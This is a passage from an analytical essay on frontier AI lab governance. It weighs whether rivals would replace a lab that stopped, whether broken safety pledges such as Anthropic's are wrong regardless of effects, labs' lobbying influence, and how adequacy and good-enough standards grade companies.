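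A frontier lab, however, is much harder to replace than a product. A customer can switch to another model in an afternoon, but to match the lab's research, a competitor needs the lab's best people, a great deal of computing power and time. The lab's departure might change little if most of its researchers went straight to rivals, but AI development would slow if many left the field or moved to safety work.

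Governments may also restrict a rival that would otherwise take a stopped lab's place. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with stronger safeguards than Mythos. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the model suspended within days on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. NDTV reports that the government lifted the ban on Anthropic on 30 June. The restriction was brief and applied to access, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic stopped its research.

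To test whether rivals would replace it if it left, a lab could announce a temporary pause, as Geoffrey Irving proposed. Before the pause began, independent forecasters could predict rivals' release dates, hiring and computing budgets for the following year, with and without the pause. Comparing those predictions with what happened would provide evidence. One trial would still leave a lot of doubt, because a rival might respond differently to a short pause than to a permanent exit.

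Someone who wants the lab to stop because stopping would improve the odds of survival needs this evidence as much as the lab does.

### Is a broken promise wrong whatever its effects?

Suppose a lab breaks a safety promise, nobody finds out, and the chance of survival rises by a tenth of a percentage point. If promises matter only for their effects, the lab did the right thing. Someone who thinks promises are binding whatever their effects can still say that the lab wronged the people who relied on the promise.

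Whether a lab keeps its promises is a separate question from whether its safeguards are adequate, since a lab can keep a weak promise perfectly and remain dangerous. Anthropic's critics often accuse it of a broken promise and inadequate safeguards together, though Habryka judges the promise and the policy separately.

Many arguments about Anthropic's promise are claims about effects, and people can check some of them. One member of the Institute's panel said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates are evidence against the simplest version of this claim. By April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both said that some of their safeguards might depend on competitors.

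Anthropic might still have influenced its rivals earlier, through the exception in its October 2024 policy. The 2026 change may also have made it harder to persuade them to restore stricter terms. Internal evidence from those companies, such as policy drafts and meeting minutes, would show whether Anthropic's choices mattered to them.

No experiment can show whether promises are binding apart from their consequences. People can narrow the disagreement by saying how large a benefit would justify breaking one. Mowshowitz accepts that a big enough benefit could justify doing something wrong, so he and a defender of Anthropic may differ mainly about the size of the benefit.

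There is also a practical reason to treat promises as firmer than a calculation would suggest. Yudkowsky warns in "Death with Dignity" that people who break ethical rules for a tiny improvement in the odds of survival usually misjudge the effect, and often make the odds worse. Readers objected that if survival matters most, people should break a rule whenever doing so truly helps. The objection is logically fair, but a company deciding whether to drop an expensive promise is badly placed to judge whether dropping it would help.

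### Can labs create political will?

Karnofsky treats the lack of support for strict rules mainly as something a lab has to work around. His critics think companies helped cause it. If politicians would have acted after a clear warning from every major lab, a company that lobbied against regulation cannot use the politicians' inaction as an excuse.

The panel's findings partly support the critics. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers faulted OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month, and for its ties to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. They also saw a gap between Hassabis's public warnings and Google's conduct, and called Google "largely uncooperative on policy". They judged Anthropic's engagement more favourably, although Anthropic's critics say it weakened an earlier California bill.

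Labs are not the only influence on governments. The order against Fable 5 shows that American officials can interrupt a release quickly when they see a threat to national security. It is much less clear that they would interrupt one because a model might escape human control, or that they would hold back every American company while China continued.

State legislators have acted too, and Illinois's SB 315 includes requirements for independent audits. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the companies' voluntary safety system began to erode before governments had established a lasting alternative. That makes a lab's lobbying especially important now, because when it drops a pledge, there may be no law requiring it to do what it had promised.

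Defenders of the labs sometimes argue both that a company must stay at the frontier because its position gives it influence over governments, and that it cannot pause because governments lack the will to make others pause. These arguments are in tension, though both can be partly true, since a lab may be able to persuade governments to pass a transparency law but not to impose a worldwide halt. Still, the more influence a lab claims, the more responsible it is for how little governments have done.

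A lab could test its influence by publishing the exact text of a law it would accept, including the conditions under which it would have to stop. It could lobby openly for that text and disclose all its political spending. If legislators rejected the law after several labs had seriously lobbied for it, Karnofsky's view of the politics would look much stronger. If they passed it, people would have to ask why the labs had not tried sooner.

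Krueger welcomed the labs' recent interest in slowing down, but said their leaders still do not tell people how urgent the risk is or how unprepared the companies are. His complaint suggests an easier first test, in which every lab would say plainly, as Hubinger did, that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and pollsters would ask the public and legislators about a halt before and after these statements.

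### When every option fails

An adequacy standard may rate every company inadequate. A researcher choosing between Anthropic and xAI would then learn little from it, and a company that expects to fail whatever it does may stop trying. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* raises a similar objection, that expecting defeat is a poor way to motivate people. Companies can also ignore whoever grades them. xAI answered the Institute's surveys for earlier editions but not for this one, though nobody outside the company knows whether its poor grades were part of the reason.

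Defenders of the adequacy standard can reply that it can also distinguish between degrees of failure. Yudkowsky's scale separated token efforts from improving ones, and the Institute's letter grades separate a D+ from an F. A researcher can use those differences to choose between employers without believing that either is safe.

They can also reply that people sometimes need to hear that every option is bad. If a traveller is offered three aircraft and none is fit to fly, she should know this before she compares them, especially if she can stay at home. If she has to leave tonight, she also needs to know which one is most likely to arrive. A coordinated halt would be like staying at home, so how useful it is to condemn all three companies depends partly on whether a halt is possible.

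A lab can always stop, and stopping does not fail in the same way. But if a much worse company took the lab's place, stopping would have met the standard while making catastrophe more likely. Some people accept this, just as they would refuse to commit a murder even to prevent two others. Anyone who cares only about the odds of catastrophe has to reject that verdict or show that stopping would change what other people do.

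### When almost anything passes

A good-enough standard has the opposite fault if a lab measures itself against its worst competitor. The standard becomes easier to meet as that competitor gets worse, even if no other company becomes safer.

Anthropic's lead over xAI and DeepSeek in the Institute's grades grew between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026 because they fell from a D to an F while Anthropic stayed at C+. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and still came second. The panel feared a collective race to the bottom, in which each company relaxes because the others might.

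A lab's decision is usually better judged against the other choices the lab could realistically have made than against the conduct of its worst rival. Karnofsky's argument depends on this stricter comparison, because he wants small improvements to add up, and they cannot if every lab is allowed to fall back towards the least careful company.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge shows how much the baseline matters:

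- **Compared with xAI's policy,** the new text looks excellent, since the panel found almost nothing in xAI's framework that would make its thresholds binding.
- **Compared with redefining the higher safety levels so that Anthropic could easily meet them,** it also looks good, because Anthropic was honest about the change.
- **Compared with keeping the 2024 pledge and its exception until a reckless rival forced the issue,** it looks much worse. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened.

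The last comparison is the most demanding of the three, and it is realistic because the policy already contained the exception. Anthropic could seriously argue that waiting would have kept its staff working towards safeguards they could not build and pushed them to understate the danger. But it would have to show that this harm outweighed the value of the promise.

Even with the right baseline, people can get the direction of an effect wrong. Karnofsky wrote in a footnote to *Success without dignity* that nearly every attempt to make the arrival of advanced AI go better also risks making it go a lot worse. He noted that people who may have done a great deal of good could also have done harm, for example by drawing attention to AI. A lab that claims to raise the chance of survival by 2 percentage points might be lowering it by the same amount.

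A minimum standard would limit the damage from such mistakes. The panel asked for a "floor of practice", verified by outsiders, so that no company could excuse dangerous work by pointing to a worse company. Labs could compete over improvements above the floor. Someone who believes in a high threshold would want the floor at 8 on the invented scale, which might stop all frontier development, while someone who believes in the gradual curve might accept a 5 if every company obeyed it.
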